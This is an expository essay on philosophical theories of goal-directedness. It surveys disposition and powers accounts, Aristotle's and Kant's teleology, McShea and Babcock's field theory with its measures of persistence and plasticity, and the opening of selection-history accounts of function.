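David Lewis proposed dealing with the live wire by asking what would happen if it kept, for long enough, the internal properties that make it live. Similarly, we can ask what the cat would do if its state of mind stayed the same when the mouse appeared. This solves the salmon case but not the cream case, because the cat's present state of mind is one in which it would go after cream. Andrew Woodfield considered adding the condition that there are no obstacles. But nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would happen unless something stopped it.

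David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would give the result in a suitable proportion of cases. This seems to handle the case of the dog, which would leave the cave on most days. But it leaves open what proportion is suitable, and it doesn't solve the problem of the cat, which would go after cream nearly every time.

Tugby concludes that facts about what a system would do are symptoms of its having a goal, not what having a goal consists in. Tugby also suggests that a goal-directed system may have a power, a real tendency towards an outcome, which it has even if the outcome never comes about. The failed definitions give some support to the first claim but less to the second, because a disposition can rest on an ordinary mechanism even if nobody can define it exactly with an "if" sentence. For example, a wine glass is fragile because of how its atoms are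 bonded, even if no such sentence defines fragility exactly.

We don't have to rely on one such sentence to find out what the cat is doing. As with the walk for a drink, we can also ask what would happen if there were nothing to get. The cat would probably lose interest if we removed every trace of mice from the hole, but it would stay where it was if we removed the cream from the fridge. This is good evidence that the cat is waiting for a mouse, though it doesn't define what waiting for a mouse is.

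### A dial inside the system

In 1979 the philosopher Fred Adams proposed that a goal-directed system has to contain a representation of its goal. In a thermostat, this could be the position of the dial. If the dial is set to 20 °C, that is the heater's goal, even when it is too cold outside for the room to get that warm. A representation, like an intention, exists in the present but can be about something that never exists, so scientists can have the goal of finding a missing element even if there is no such element.

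It is doubtful that a thermostat represents anything. Tugby objects that representing something, especially something that does not exist, seems to require a mind, and that we are probably speaking metaphorically when we say a thermostat does so. Yin holds that the set temperature does represent a future state, but that the preference for that temperature belongs to whoever set the dial, not to the thermostat.

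Suppose that the thermostat's knob slips on its spindle, so that the pointer is at 20 °C but the heater now responds to the gap between the room's temperature and 17 °C. If the thermostat represents 20 °C, because that is what the pointer means to its users, then the goal comes from their minds, as in an intention account. If it represents 17 °C, because the heater works towards that temperature, then the representation gets its content from the heater's behaviour. But Adams needed the representation to settle the goal in cases where the behaviour does not.

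Animals have no users who could settle what a reference value represents. In Yin's example, sensors in an artery in the neck signal blood pressure to the brainstem. Neurons there have a built-in firing rate that serves as the reference value, and the difference between this and the incoming signal can change the heart rate. As with a desire for water, what that firing rate represents would have to depend on what the system does or on what similar systems did for the animal's ancestors.

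Some feedback systems have no separate part that could represent a goal. In a simple version of Watt's governor, the engine's steady speed depends jointly on the weight of the arms, the shape of the linkage, the steam valve and the load on the engine. Adams would have to say either that this engine has no goal, although it is a standard example of a machine that has one, or that the whole mechanism represents the speed it maintains.

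## Goals as tendencies built into things

A seed makes no plans, yet it grows into one kind of plant and not another. Aristotle thought this was enough to give it an end, or goal. On his version of the disposition account, a thing tends towards its end because of what it is, even if it never reaches that end. Since the 1980s several philosophers have revived the idea, and some of them attribute the same kind of directedness to a lump of salt or an electron.

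### Why teeth come up in the right places

In Book II of the *Physics*, Aristotle held that a natural thing, such as a growing tree, contains its own source of change, while a bed does not. Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker, had remarked that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, it would grow into wood, not another bed. So a tree's goal, unlike a bed's, is within the tree itself.

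Aristotle considered an opponent who denies that nature has any ends. On this view, rain falls because water rises, cools and comes down again, not in order to make the corn grow, though the corn happens to benefit. If the rain spoils the crop on the threshing floor, nobody supposes that it fell in order to do so. The opponent suggests that perhaps front teeth also come up sharp and back teeth broad from necessity, and just happen to be good for biting and grinding. Empedocles, a century earlier, had suggested that animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, while others, such as his oxen with human faces, died out.

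Aristotle's main reply is an argument from regularity:

1. Teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always.
2. Coincidences do not happen always or nearly always.
3. Such things are either coincidences or for an end.
4. So teeth come up for an end.

The third step is the weak one. Shadows get shorter every morning, which is neither a coincidence nor for the sake of anything. Aristotle's example of something too regular to be a coincidence is frequent rain in winter, so the argument seems to imply that winter rain has a purpose too. Scholars still disagree about whether he accepted that conclusion.

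A result can also occur regularly without being an end. Every animal's life finishes in death, but Aristotle thought it absurd of a poet to write that a dead man had reached the end for which he was born. He held that a last stage counts as an end only if it is best. So he could not identify ends by regularity alone, and also needed the idea that some results are better than others.

His second argument compares nature with craft. If houses grew, they would go up in the same order as builders build them, with the foundations first. Since a builder's earlier steps are for the sake of the later ones, Aristotle concluded that nature's are too. But a builder lays the foundations first because the builder knows that walls need them. A seed knows nothing, so the order of its growth must have a different explanation.

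### Ends without deliberation

Aristotle held that animals other than humans make things without craft, inquiry or deliberation, but that a swallow still builds its nest for an end, as a spider does its web. He extended this view to plants, which send their roots down rather than up to get nourishment. Buridan, who thought that every end needs a mind, later concluded that the swallow does not build its nest for an end.

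Even skilled people often act without deliberating. A good typist does not think about where the letters are. Aristotle added that if the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, the timber would turn into ships by nature. He thought the best illustration was a doctor who heals himself, because the doctor is both the source of the change and the thing that changes.

The doctor who treats himself is an imperfect illustration, for a reason Aristotle gave earlier in the book. The patient only happens to be a doctor, whereas a tree contains the source of its own growth by nature. The doctor also knows what health is, and the typist once had to learn the keyboard on purpose. These examples show that someone can pursue an end without thinking about it at the time, but Aristotle needed to show that things that never think can also have ends.

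Aristotle also draws on the distinction between *potentiality* and *actuality*. A sleeping builder is potentially building, because he still can build, and is actually building when he is at work. A seed is likewise potentially a plant, and growth makes this potential actual. We can only specify a potential by saying what it is a potential for, so a description of the seed must mention the mature plant, even though the plant does not act on the seed. Aristotle wrote that an end is a starting point of reasoning, not of action. Someone who knows that a saw is for cutting can work out that it must be iron, but the future cutting does not cause it to be iron. In living things, the mature form also exists beforehand in the parent, which starts the growth.

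A seed can therefore have an end without a mind and without any influence from the future. It can also fail to reach that end, since a thing reaches its end only if nothing impedes it. Aristotle compared deformed animals to a slip of the pen or a wrong dose of medicine. But it is not obvious what counts as an impediment. A dry seed can stay a seed for years, so we could say that water impedes its staying a seed just as well as we say that drought impedes its growth. Aristotle would reply that growing, unlike lying dormant, belongs to the seed's nature, but this assumes that we already know what the seed's end is.

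### Kant's tree

Immanuel Kant agreed that we cannot understand living things without thinking of them as having ends, but denied that we can know they do. His *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) first sets aside cases in which one thing is merely useful to another. A retreating sea may leave sand in which pines thrive, but that does not mean the sea withdrew for the sake of the pines.

*Inner purposiveness* requires more. The thing must be, in a sense, both the cause and the effect of itself. Kant's example is a tree, which meets this description in three ways:

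- It produces other trees of the same species.
- It builds itself up by turning what it takes in into its own material.
- Its parts keep one another going. The tree produces leaves, for instance, and would die if it lost them again and again.

In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it. A watch cannot replace a missing wheel, repair itself or make other watches, because a watchmaker arranged its parts. Whether a thing produces its own parts is a better test than regularity. Winter rain and morning shadows do not meet this test, and neither does a homing missile, which corrects its course but does not make its own parts.

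Kant argued that human minds understand a whole by starting from its parts. When the parts seem to depend on the whole, as in a tree, we can make sense of this only by comparing the thing to something designed according to an idea. He did not conclude that trees really have ends. He thought we should look for mechanical explanations as far as they will go, but also ask what each part is for, as an anatomist does on finding an unfamiliar organ. He called this principle *regulative*, meaning that it guides our inquiries without describing the things themselves. He thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws not arranged by design.

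On Kant's view, the puzzle about future causes does not arise, because we never claim to know that the end is among the causes of growth. But this restriction seems too strong. Whether leaves and trunk keep each other alive does not depend on how human minds work. Trees have inner purposiveness, whoever is judging them, if it consists in that mutual dependence. If it consists in something more, such as a design, Kant was right that we cannot discover it by observing the tree.

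### Properties that do something

Recent defenders of built-in tendencies start from properties that any object might have. In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye treat dispositions as fairly uncontroversial, and powers as hypothetical properties that philosophers posit to explain them. Everyone agrees that two electrons tend to repel each other, but philosophers disagree about why.

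*Categoricalists* think that a property such as charge settles only what a thing is like. On their view, a thing's behavior also depends on the laws of nature, which could have been different, so electrons attract one another in some other possible world. Powers theorists think that nothing could have an electron's charge without tending to repel electrons, because that tendency is at least part of having the charge.

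Tugby argues that we learn about the world only through what things do, so it is unclear how we could know about categorical properties if they are distinct from what things do. But powers may be no easier to know. Anna Marmodoro, who considers powers indispensable to science, argues that experiments reveal what powers do but not what they are, and she calls powers "black boxes".

The case for powers is strongest for the smallest things. A wine glass's fragility can be explained by how its parts are bonded, but an electron has no parts as far as physicists know, so its charge can't be explained that way. An electron alone in an otherwise empty universe would presumably still tend to repel other electrons. If an electron can have a tendency toward something that never happens, it is not so strange for a seed to have a tendency to mature even if it never does.

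### Is a power like a thought?

A thought is the most familiar example of something present that points to something absent. In 1874 Franz Brentano proposed that this feature, which philosophers call *intentionality*, distinguishes minds from everything else. George Molnar's *Powers* (2003) argues that powers such as solubility have it too. Salt can be soluble even if it never dissolves, just as a person can think about a unicorn even though there are none. Molnar called this *physical intentionality* and held that it involves neither consciousness nor representation.

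Most powers theorists think this goes too far. As Tugby reports, Marmodoro objects that a thought can be about something without doing anything to produce it. Someone can believe in unicorns without tending to produce one, but an activated power works towards its outcome.

Alexander Bird argues that Molnar confused vagueness with chance in another of his comparisons. We can think of a pint pot as being somewhere on the bar without thinking of it as being in any particular place. Molnar found similar vagueness in an electron fired at a screen through two slits, since nobody can predict where it will land. But the thought leaves out the pot's position, whereas the electron will land in one definite place and nothing yet determines which.

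Thoughts also depend on how we describe their objects. Someone may believe that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* without believing that Mary Ann Evans did, though they were the same person. Molnar suggested that powers are similar. Acid can turn litmus paper red, and red is the colour of post boxes, but it sounds wrong to say that acid can turn litmus paper the colour of post boxes. In *Finality revived*, Oderberg (2017) agrees with Bird that this is only because the wording is ambiguous. The claim is true if it means the colour that post boxes actually are, but false if it means whatever colour they happen to be, because painting them blue would not change what acid does to paper.

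Oderberg adds that the possible absence of an object is not unique to minds or powers. The sentence "It is possible that there are golden mountains" can be true even if there are none, and it describes neither a mind nor a power. Not all mental states and powers have this feature, either. A person can know only what is true, and some powers are certain to have their effect. For example, on average, half of any sample of uranium-238 will decay in 4.5 billion years, whatever else happens to it.

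*A Defense of Physical Intentionality*, a chapter in William Bauer's 2022 book, still defends a version of Molnar's view. But the objections leave little reason to call the directedness of powers intentionality, and calling it that does not explain how the directedness works.

Oderberg proposes instead that directedness is *specific indifference*. A power has a specific range of outcomes, and within that range it is indifferent to the circumstances. Salt in water dissolves rather than turning into gold, and it does so on any day, in a glass or in a bucket. This makes directedness less mysterious, but it also makes it require very little. A stone that can roll down any slope has specific indifference, but that does not yet give us anything that looks like a goal.

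### The salt that never dissolves

Nick Kroll, in *Teleological Dispositions* (2017), takes directedness as basic and describes it by what it does. The account has three main theses, numbered T2 to T4. Put plainly, they are:

- T2. A property is a disposition if and only if having it is being in a state directed at a certain end, namely that the thing does something in certain circumstances.
- T3. Being disposed to dissolve when in water is the very same property as being in a state directed at the end of dissolving when in water.
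- T4. When a disposition is activated, the thing either gives the result immediately or begins a process directed at that result.

Kroll adds the principle that if a process is directed at an end, then, because it is so directed, the end would come about if the process continued uninterrupted.

Suppose a chemist uses up a lump of salt in making hydrochloric acid, so that it never touches water. According to T3, the salt was directed at dissolving in water for as long as it existed. T4 does not apply, since nothing activated the disposition. If someone drops another lump into a glass of water and fishes it out half dissolved, T4 does apply, because a process directed at the salt's dissolving began and would have dissolved it completely if nobody had interrupted the process. Neither case requires a future event in which the salt dissolves.

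An object can be in the right circumstances for a disposition without the disposition being activated. A vase dropped in bubble wrap, for example, may not even begin to break. Kroll uses a similar case against Manley and Wasserman's proposal that a disposition must give its result in a suitable proportion of cases. A computer's processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many tasks, which is why engineers add a fan. Anyone clever enough to build such a processor would add one, so the processor stays cool in nearly every case in which it runs many tasks, even though it is still disposed to overheat.

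Kroll rejects defining directedness as what would happen without interruption, using a variant of an example from the linguist Fred Landman. Mary, a very poor swimmer, believes she must swim across the Atlantic to save her soul. She sets off from Boston and drowns after an hour. If nothing had ever interrupted her swim, not even exhaustion, she would have reached the other side, but she was only trying to swim across the Atlantic, not swimming across it.

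The example also shows that Kroll's directedness differs from having a goal. Mary's goal was to cross the ocean, but her swim was not directed at that end in Kroll's sense. Kroll also counts the expansion of the universe as directed at further expansion, but denies that this is its goal or purpose.

### Tugby's powers theory

Tugby builds on Kroll's account by defining a goal as the end of a power that is plastic and persistent. An electron's power to repel other electrons has an end but not a goal. A marble rolling towards you has no goal either, since it does not return to its path if someone knocks it aside. A homing missile does return to its path, so it has a goal. Tugby expects that most powers with goals will belong to systems with negative feedback.

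The extra condition helps with Aristotle's problem about death. On Oderberg's view, being mortal is a power, so a person would be directed at dying much as salt is directed at dissolving. But when a doctor cures one disease, the body does not compensate by developing another. Death is therefore what the power is directed at without being a goal, and we do not have to decide whether death is good.

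A thing can have a power without using it, so it can have a goal in two ways. A missile in storage has *latent* goal-directedness, which becomes *active* when the missile is launched and seeks a target. A thermostat that nobody ever switches on has only latent goal-directedness.

Goal failure was a serious problem for definitions like Nagel's, but we should expect it if goals are tendencies built into things. A bird of prey that keeps missing because shadows confuse it still has the power to kill. It exercises that power when it dives, and it would make a kill if nothing interfered. The bird's goal depends on what that power is directed at, not on the outcome of the dive.

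This works well when the power is intact. But a bird with very poor eyesight may be unable to kill anything and still dive at its prey. Tugby attributes the power to birds with the right anatomy and psychology, which this one lacks. Tugby also allows that something inside a bird can interfere with its powers, so perhaps this bird still has the power and its bad eyes interfere with it. But if a missing ability can count as interference, people might have a power to fly that their lack of wings interferes with.

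Many animals also have too many powers for a disposition account to pick out their goal. Scheffler's cat, crouching at a hole, can catch both mice and birds, and both powers are plastic and persistent. Saying that the cat's goal is the end of whichever power is active doesn't explain what makes the mouse-catching power the active one.

Tugby discusses a similar case, of a doctor who could use the same skills to heal or to murder. Tugby answers that a kind doctor does not have an immediate power to murder, only a power to acquire one by undergoing a radical psychological change. This seems wrong, because the doctor already knows which drugs are lethal and how to inject them, and lacks only the wish to do so. If wishes determine which immediate powers we have, then they also determine our goals, and the theory has to rely partly on the intention account.

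The heater raises a different problem, because its behaviour fitted both a goal of 20 °C and a goal of 19.1 °C with a constant amount of extra heat. Tugby can say that the heater's power is directed at only one of these temperatures. But if the heater has no separate part that adds the constant amount, it is hard to see how we could find out which one.

### Does "directed at" explain anything?

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This explanation rules out the possibility that the patients were just tired already, but we learn nothing else about opium from it. Explaining a seed's growth by saying that the seed is directed at maturity may be just as uninformative.

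It is not always a mistake for an explanation to stop at a basic property. Physicists have no deeper explanation of why an electron has its charge, but charge obeys exact rules. For example, doubling the distance between two electrons reduces the force between them to a quarter. Charge also helps to explain what electrons do in magnets, wires and atoms. Adding that an electron is "directed at" repelling other electrons does not improve any of these predictions. Similarly, a biologist who knows how a seed responds to water, cold and light would not predict anything new on learning that it is directed at maturity.

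Kroll's argument, however, is about explanation rather than prediction. Suppose an object has a fundamental disposition. Something about the object should explain what it would do in various circumstances, but it has no parts that could explain this. A basic state of being directed at an end would. Without such a state, it might just be a brute fact that the object would do one thing and not another.

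This is a fair objection to someone who offers only "if" sentences. Categoricalists can answer it by appealing to laws, and for anything with parts we can usually appeal to a mechanism. So the argument is stronger for electrons, which nobody in this debate thinks have goals, than for seeds and missiles.

Tugby acknowledges Manley and Wasserman's complaint that Kroll's directedness is no easier to understand than dispositions themselves. McKitrick's *Indirect Directness* concludes that the account does not adequately explain directedness unless Kroll clarifies several points, including how activation works. Kroll also needs to clarify what counts as an interruption. Salt that continues to dissolve without interruption becomes half dissolved before it is fully dissolved, so Kroll's principle alone does not explain why removing the salt at the halfway point counts as an interruption rather than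 the end of the process. We have to know already that the process is directed at complete dissolving, just as Aristotle had to know what the seed was growing into.

### Does directedness need Plato?

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong objected that an object with an unused power "points to a thing that does not exist". Tugby replies by distinguishing types from particular events. The salt is directed at dissolving in general, not at any particular instance of it, much as the person in the kitchen wanted a glass of water but no particular one. On this view, directedness is a relation between two types of property, solubility and dissolving.

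Many followers of Aristotle hold that a type exists only if it has at least one instance. On that view, in a world where no soluble thing ever dissolves, there would be no such type as dissolving for solubility to be related to. Tugby therefore sides with followers of Plato, who hold that types exist whether or not they have instances.

Oderberg denies that directedness is a relation, because a person could have the power of hearing in a world without sounds, and salt could be soluble in a world without water. Oderberg also argues that Tugby's explanation is circular. The relation between solubility and dissolving is the same whether the salt is in a jar or in a glass of water, so it does not distinguish being able to dissolve from actually dissolving. Calling it the relation of *directedness* to mark this difference uses the idea that the relation was supposed to explain.

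Oderberg seems right that we do not need Platonic abstract objects here. A car moving at 60 miles an hour would cover 60 miles in the next hour at that speed, even if it is about to stop at a red light. We describe its present motion by mentioning a journey that never takes place, without supposing that the car is related to an abstract journey. But the comparison also raises a problem for Oderberg, because the car's speed is not *for* a 60-mile journey. If "directed at dissolving" only specifies the salt's present state, that state may not be for anything either.

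Impossible goals are harder for any theory based on powers to explain. Tugby borrows the example of Smith, who is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. It is odd to say that Smith has a power to do this. Tugby suggests there could be types of property whose instances are physically impossible, since scientists reason about things like frictionless surfaces. Powers could then be directed at these types.

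Tugby doubts that this works for logically impossible goals. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann's proof about π showed that no such construction exists. These people had a goal, but they never had the power to reach it. Tugby considers giving a separate account of the goals of intentional actions, and admits that this would make the theory less unified. But a separate account seems unavoidable unless we deny that anyone ever tried to square the circle.

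### Do whole systems have powers?

Even if electrons have powers, it does not follow that missiles and birds do. In 2016 Bird argued that philosophers had been too quick to find powers in large, complicated things. Tugby answers that we need powers to explain what these things do. Nobody would explain how the thymus, a gland in the chest, contributes to immunity by tracking its electrons and protons. Different mechanisms can also produce the same kind of system. If a device tends to regulate temperature in the right way, we can be fairly sure it is a thermostat without opening it.

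Tugby accepts that a system's powers depend on the powers of its parts, but denies that they reduce to them. That is a reasonable defence of describing whole systems, but it fits uneasily with the claim that goals are irreducible. The powers of the electrons in a missile are directed at repelling other electrons, not at hitting aircraft. If the arrangement of the parts is enough to direct the missile at an aircraft, an account of its sensors, circuits and fins already explains the goal. If the missile as a whole has some further directedness, Tugby's view faces the same objection as Kodaj's "spooky" teleology, since the parts already account for every turn.

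Organisms are better candidates than missiles, for the reason Kant gave. A missile's sensors would last as long if it never flew, but a muscle cell survives only while the rest of the animal keeps it alive. In that sense, what the whole animal does helps explain why its parts exist. But each cell stays alive by taking oxygen and sugar from the fluid around it, and the heart and lungs keep up the supply. Biologists can explain all of this by describing what each part does to the others, without attributing a further power to the animal as a whole.

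## Goals as guidance from surrounding fields

Knowing how an animal's parts work does not always tell us where it will go. A sea turtle's brain and flippers let it swim and steer, but it finds the beach where it hatched by using the Earth's magnetic field, which surrounds it wherever it swims. In 2012 the biologist Daniel McShea proposed that all goal-directed things work in roughly this way. In his *field theory*, they move or change inside a larger physical structure, a *field*, that guides them.

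In this theory, a magnetic field that exists now guides the turtle, so the turtle's future arrival doesn't have to be a cause. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that the apparent influence of a later time is really the influence of a wider region of space. Because the field covers the whole area, it can guide the turtle from many starting points (plasticity) and bring it back after a current drags it off course (persistence).

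A field in this sense must be physical, must be larger than the thing it guides and contain it, and must act across a region. This excludes one billiard ball hitting another but includes many other things, such as the sloping bank that returns rain to a lake. Babcock and McShea even treat the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field. These mosquitoes can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou. Each caribou reacts only to the insects near it, but the herd drifts towards places with fewer of them, much as if it were following a chemical gradient.

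This definition is so broad that we can find a field around almost anything, but in particular cases we can test whether a field has any effect. Dung beetles roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it, and at night they steer by the Milky Way. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way. This shows that the beetles need the sky, but anyone who thinks they steer by sight would expect the same result. Field theory differs in claiming that the direction comes only from the field, not from the machinery inside the beetle.

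### A bacterium in a food gradient

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs. Between runs it tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. Suppose that a piece of sugar is dissolving in the middle of a dish:

1. The sugar spreads out and forms a gradient, so that at every point in the dish the concentration is higher on the side nearer the middle.
2. As the bacterium swims, it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago.
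3. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tends to wait longer before it tumbles again. Suppose that it swims at 20 micrometres per second, and that runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds and runs away from it last 1 second. One run in each direction then leaves it 10 micrometres nearer the sugar.
4. A small current turns the bacterium round. The concentration now falls as it swims, so it soon tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Runs that happen to lead towards the sugar still last longer, so it starts to make progress again.

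The bacterium does not need a map or any record of its earlier path, because the gradient is present wherever the current carries it. In a dish with no gradient, the bacterium still runs and tumbles, but in no particular direction overall. Field theorists conclude that the field directs the movement that the bacterium's inner mechanism produces.

That division is too neat, because a bacterium cannot tell which way the sugar lies from the concentration at a single point. Its inner mechanism has to compare concentrations over time. The gradient also does not determine whether a bacterium will climb it, since a chemical that attracts one species may repel another. Babcock and McShea accept that a field is not enough by itself, and point out that most things in the Milky Way do not steer by it. The field carries information about where the sugar is, but the bacterium's mechanism determines whether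 it approaches or avoids that place.

### Sunflowers and satellite signals

Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west during the day. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) points out that if a passing animal bends one the wrong way, the light brings it back into line. Sunflowers in a greenhouse with a fixed light stop turning from east to west. But outdoors they also swing back to the east at night, before sunrise. An internal clock must guide this movement, since there is no sunlight to follow, though sunlight on earlier days helped set the clock.

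*Field goals* (2022) compares the sunflower to a self-driving car that uses satellite signals to reach a waypoint. Both can recover from errors because the light or the signals reach them wherever they are. But the sunflower turns towards the source of its light, while the car uses the satellite signals only to work out its own position. Two cars parked side by side receive the same signals but may drive to different towns if their passengers entered different addresses.

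A field theorist could say that the passenger's intention is a second field that surrounds the car's behaviour and gives it a destination. But a passenger can enter an address, get out and forget it, and the car will still go there. By then, only the address stored in the memory, a small part inside the car, distinguishes the car's goal from that of the car next to it.

### The argument against inner natures

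Aristotle thought that a hammer gets its end from the person who makes it, while an oak has its end within itself. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, call this distinction a mistake. They argue that there is no evidence for inner natures that guide things, and that belief in them eventually led to belief in special life forces. In their view, all guidance comes from outside, as it does for the hammer, but the outside source need not be a mind.

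They find signs of trouble in Aristotle's own biology. He believed that in sexual reproduction the father's semen carries a form, which directs the growth of material from the mother. But he also believed that shellfish arise from earth and water warmed in the right way, with no parent to supply a form. If shellfish do not develop for an end, whole species appear regularly by coincidence, which Aristotle's argument about teeth had ruled out. If they do, something can have an end without getting it from an inner nature.

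The historian of philosophy James Lennox has argued that occasional cases would pose no problem, since an accident can sometimes bring about what is normally an end, as when Aristotle's creditor happened to meet his debtor at the market. But a species that always reproduced by such accidents would be much harder to explain. Field theory avoids this difficulty because it holds that the surrounding conditions directed the materials.

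This is a problem for Aristotle, but it is weak evidence against inner guidance, because shellfish have parents. Even if they did come from warm mud, saying that the mud directed their growth would not explain why it produced an oyster and not a worm. An inner source of direction also doesn't have to be mysterious. For example, a bacterium inherits its tendency to swim towards sugar, and biologists can trace that tendency to particular proteins.

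### Measuring goal-directedness

An advantage of field theory's interest in persistence and plasticity is that researchers can measure both. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves a thing makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. If a bacterium can move only left or right, then R = 0.5. If 52 of its 100 moves take it closer, its persistence is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. Random movement scores 0 on average, and a thing that always moves closer scores 1.

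Lee and McShea measure plasticity by plotting the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and taking the slope S of the best-fitting line. Plasticity is 1/S. A thing that always goes straight to its goal scores 1, because each extra metre of starting distance adds one metre to its path.

They applied these measures to *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a gradient of an attractive chemical, and to a person searching a metal plate with one finger for a hidden heat source. The person repeated the search 40 times and, on average, noticed the heat only within about 10 centimetres of the source.

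| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | About 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances |
| Plasticity | 0.71 and 0.50, for two finishing lines | 0.18 |

Lee and McShea warn against reading this as a contest between bacteria and people, since the two tasks were so different. The measures are more useful for comparing similar things, such as two species of migrating bird or successive models of a cleaning robot.

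But a researcher must choose the goal before calculating either number. Lee and McShea drew the bacteria's two finishing lines at arbitrary points along the channel, and nothing suggests the bacteria were aiming for either. The plasticity scores also leave out every bacterium that failed to reach the line while being tracked on camera. So the measures can show how reliably and directly a thing approaches a place, but not whether that place is its goal.

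A stone dropped down a well would score a perfect 1 on both of Lee and McShea's measures. McShea and Babcock accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, but only slightly, because it contains no further levels of fields and guided parts. That is a reasonable way to rank a beetle above a ball, but it can give the opposite result from Lee and McShea's scale.

### Are genes an inner guide?

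Babcock and McShea argue that genes do not guide an embryo's growth, though they seem to be an obvious example of guidance from within. Genes produce the substances the embryo needs, they say, but no cell's genes contain a map of the whole body. In an early fruit fly embryo, for example, gradients of molecules run from one end to the other, and cells develop into parts of the head or the body according to where they lie in those gradients.

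Experiments on flatworms support the claim that genes alone do not determine the form a body takes. If researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and alter the electrical state of the remaining piece, it can grow a head at each end. When they cut it again, it grows two heads again, although its genes have not changed.

Babcock and McShea also argue that a body would be very fragile if each cell carried complete instructions for where to go and when. They compare it to a self-driving car with every turn of the wheel programmed in advance, in which one small error would ruin the rest of the journey. This is a good argument that cells must respond to their surroundings, but it does not show that the goal comes from outside, because responding to the road does not give a car its destination.

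The gradients are also inside the embryo, and the embryo's own cells make many of them, which sounds like what Aristotle had in mind. Babcock and McShea reply that "outside" depends on the level we are considering, so a gradient can be outside the cells it guides but inside the embryo. They also reply that the species' environment shaped those gradients through natural selection. But natural selection explains how embryos came to develop as they do, not what guides one now. Babcock and McShea also accept that whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat depends mainly on its genes. If those embryos have different goals, the difference lies mostly in their genes.

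### Wants as fields in the brain

An intention also seems to guide a person from within. McShea and Babcock suggest that a want is a field, perhaps a large pattern of activity in the brain that surrounds the smaller systems for thinking and moving. Someone walking to the post office may stop to talk to a neighbour or step off the pavement to avoid a dog, but the want lasts through these distractions and brings the person back to the errand. McShea adds that wants feel large and change slowly compared with thoughts, as we would expect if wants surrounded thoughts.

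McShea and Babcock mean this literally, though they admit that it is speculative and that neuroscience offers no positive support for it. The errand is poor evidence, because something doesn't have to be large to last through distractions. A note in the person's pocket, for example, would also bring them back to the errand.

Wants have causes outside the person too. The smell of a bakery can make people want bread, and advertisers can predict roughly what proportion of an audience will want a product. Babcock and McShea take such cases to show that still larger fields guide our wants. But the same smell does not make someone who has just eaten want bread, so wants also depend on the person's own condition.

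### Searching for what is not there

Field theory can easily explain goals that a thing fails to reach, since a turtle that dies on the way home was still following a magnetic field. A search for something that does not exist, such as the Holy Grail, is harder to explain. But the guiding field does not have to come from the goal. Lee and McShea give the example of a person feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark, where the field is the shape of the wall. The wall could guide the person's hand in the same way if there were no switch, but it could also guide someone looking for a crack in the plaster. To say which of them is looking for a switch, we have to mention what each one wants, and calling that want a field does not explain how it can be about a switch that isn't there.

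The same difficulty arises for Lee and McShea's bacteria. The chemical in the channel attracts *E. coli*, but they cannot digest it. The bacteria were succeeding if their goal was a higher concentration of that chemical, but failing if their goal was food. The gradient and the bacteria's movements are the same on either description, so we cannot use them to determine which is correct.

### Agency as internal control

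If all guidance comes from outside, it is unclear how anything could guide itself. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, answer that a thing acts as an agent to the extent that fields inside it control its own parts. In their example, a strong current carries one swimmer away from a beach and out to sea. Another swims out to escape noisy children, and a want inside that swimmer's brain controls the movement. They regard both movements as goal-directed, but only the second as the swimmer's own.

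On this account, agency comes in degrees and does not require life. A hurricane has a little, because its rotation shapes its own eye. A bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because outside it only the bacterium's own mechanism affects where it goes. Babcock and McShea accept this consequence, even though a bacterium that stays outside will starve. They think organisms do best when they give up some control to their surroundings.

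This answers the charge that field theory leaves no room for agents, but it also weakens the claim that direction comes from outside. A want in the brain is outside the systems that move the arms, but it is inside the swimmer, which is all most people mean when they say the swimmer's goal comes from within. Babcock and McShea also count the swimmer's drift out to sea as goal-directed, but the current determines only where the swimmer goes, and the swimmer may be struggling to get back to the beach.

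## Goals fixed by past outcomes in evolution and training

The ancestry of Lee and McShea's *E. coli* might settle whether the bacteria were seeking food or only the chemical in their channel. If earlier bacteria that swam towards such chemicals usually found food, and left more descendants as a result, then the swimming is for finding food, even in a channel that contains no food.

On the *selection-history account*, the purpose of a trait or tendency is the past effect for which it was kept or copied. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebras, which have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, so those zebras left more offspring than plainer ones, and the offspring inherited the stripes. The effect that explains the offspring's stripes therefore came before them, although the explanation sounds as if an effect were producing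 its own cause.

Most writers on this view discuss the *functions* of parts such as hearts and stripes, rather than the goals of behaviour. But a tendency to behave in a certain way can also have a function. On the simplest selection-history account of goals, the goal of a piece of behaviour is the function of the tendency that produces it.

### Wright's formula

Larry Wright gave the idea its best-known form in 1973. As Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, sets it out, the function of X is Z when:

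- X is there because it does Z; and
- Z is a result of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping, unlike the noise, helps to explain why animals have hearts. The same reasoning applies to artefacts. Cars have windscreen wipers because wipers clear the rain, so clearing rain is the wipers' function.

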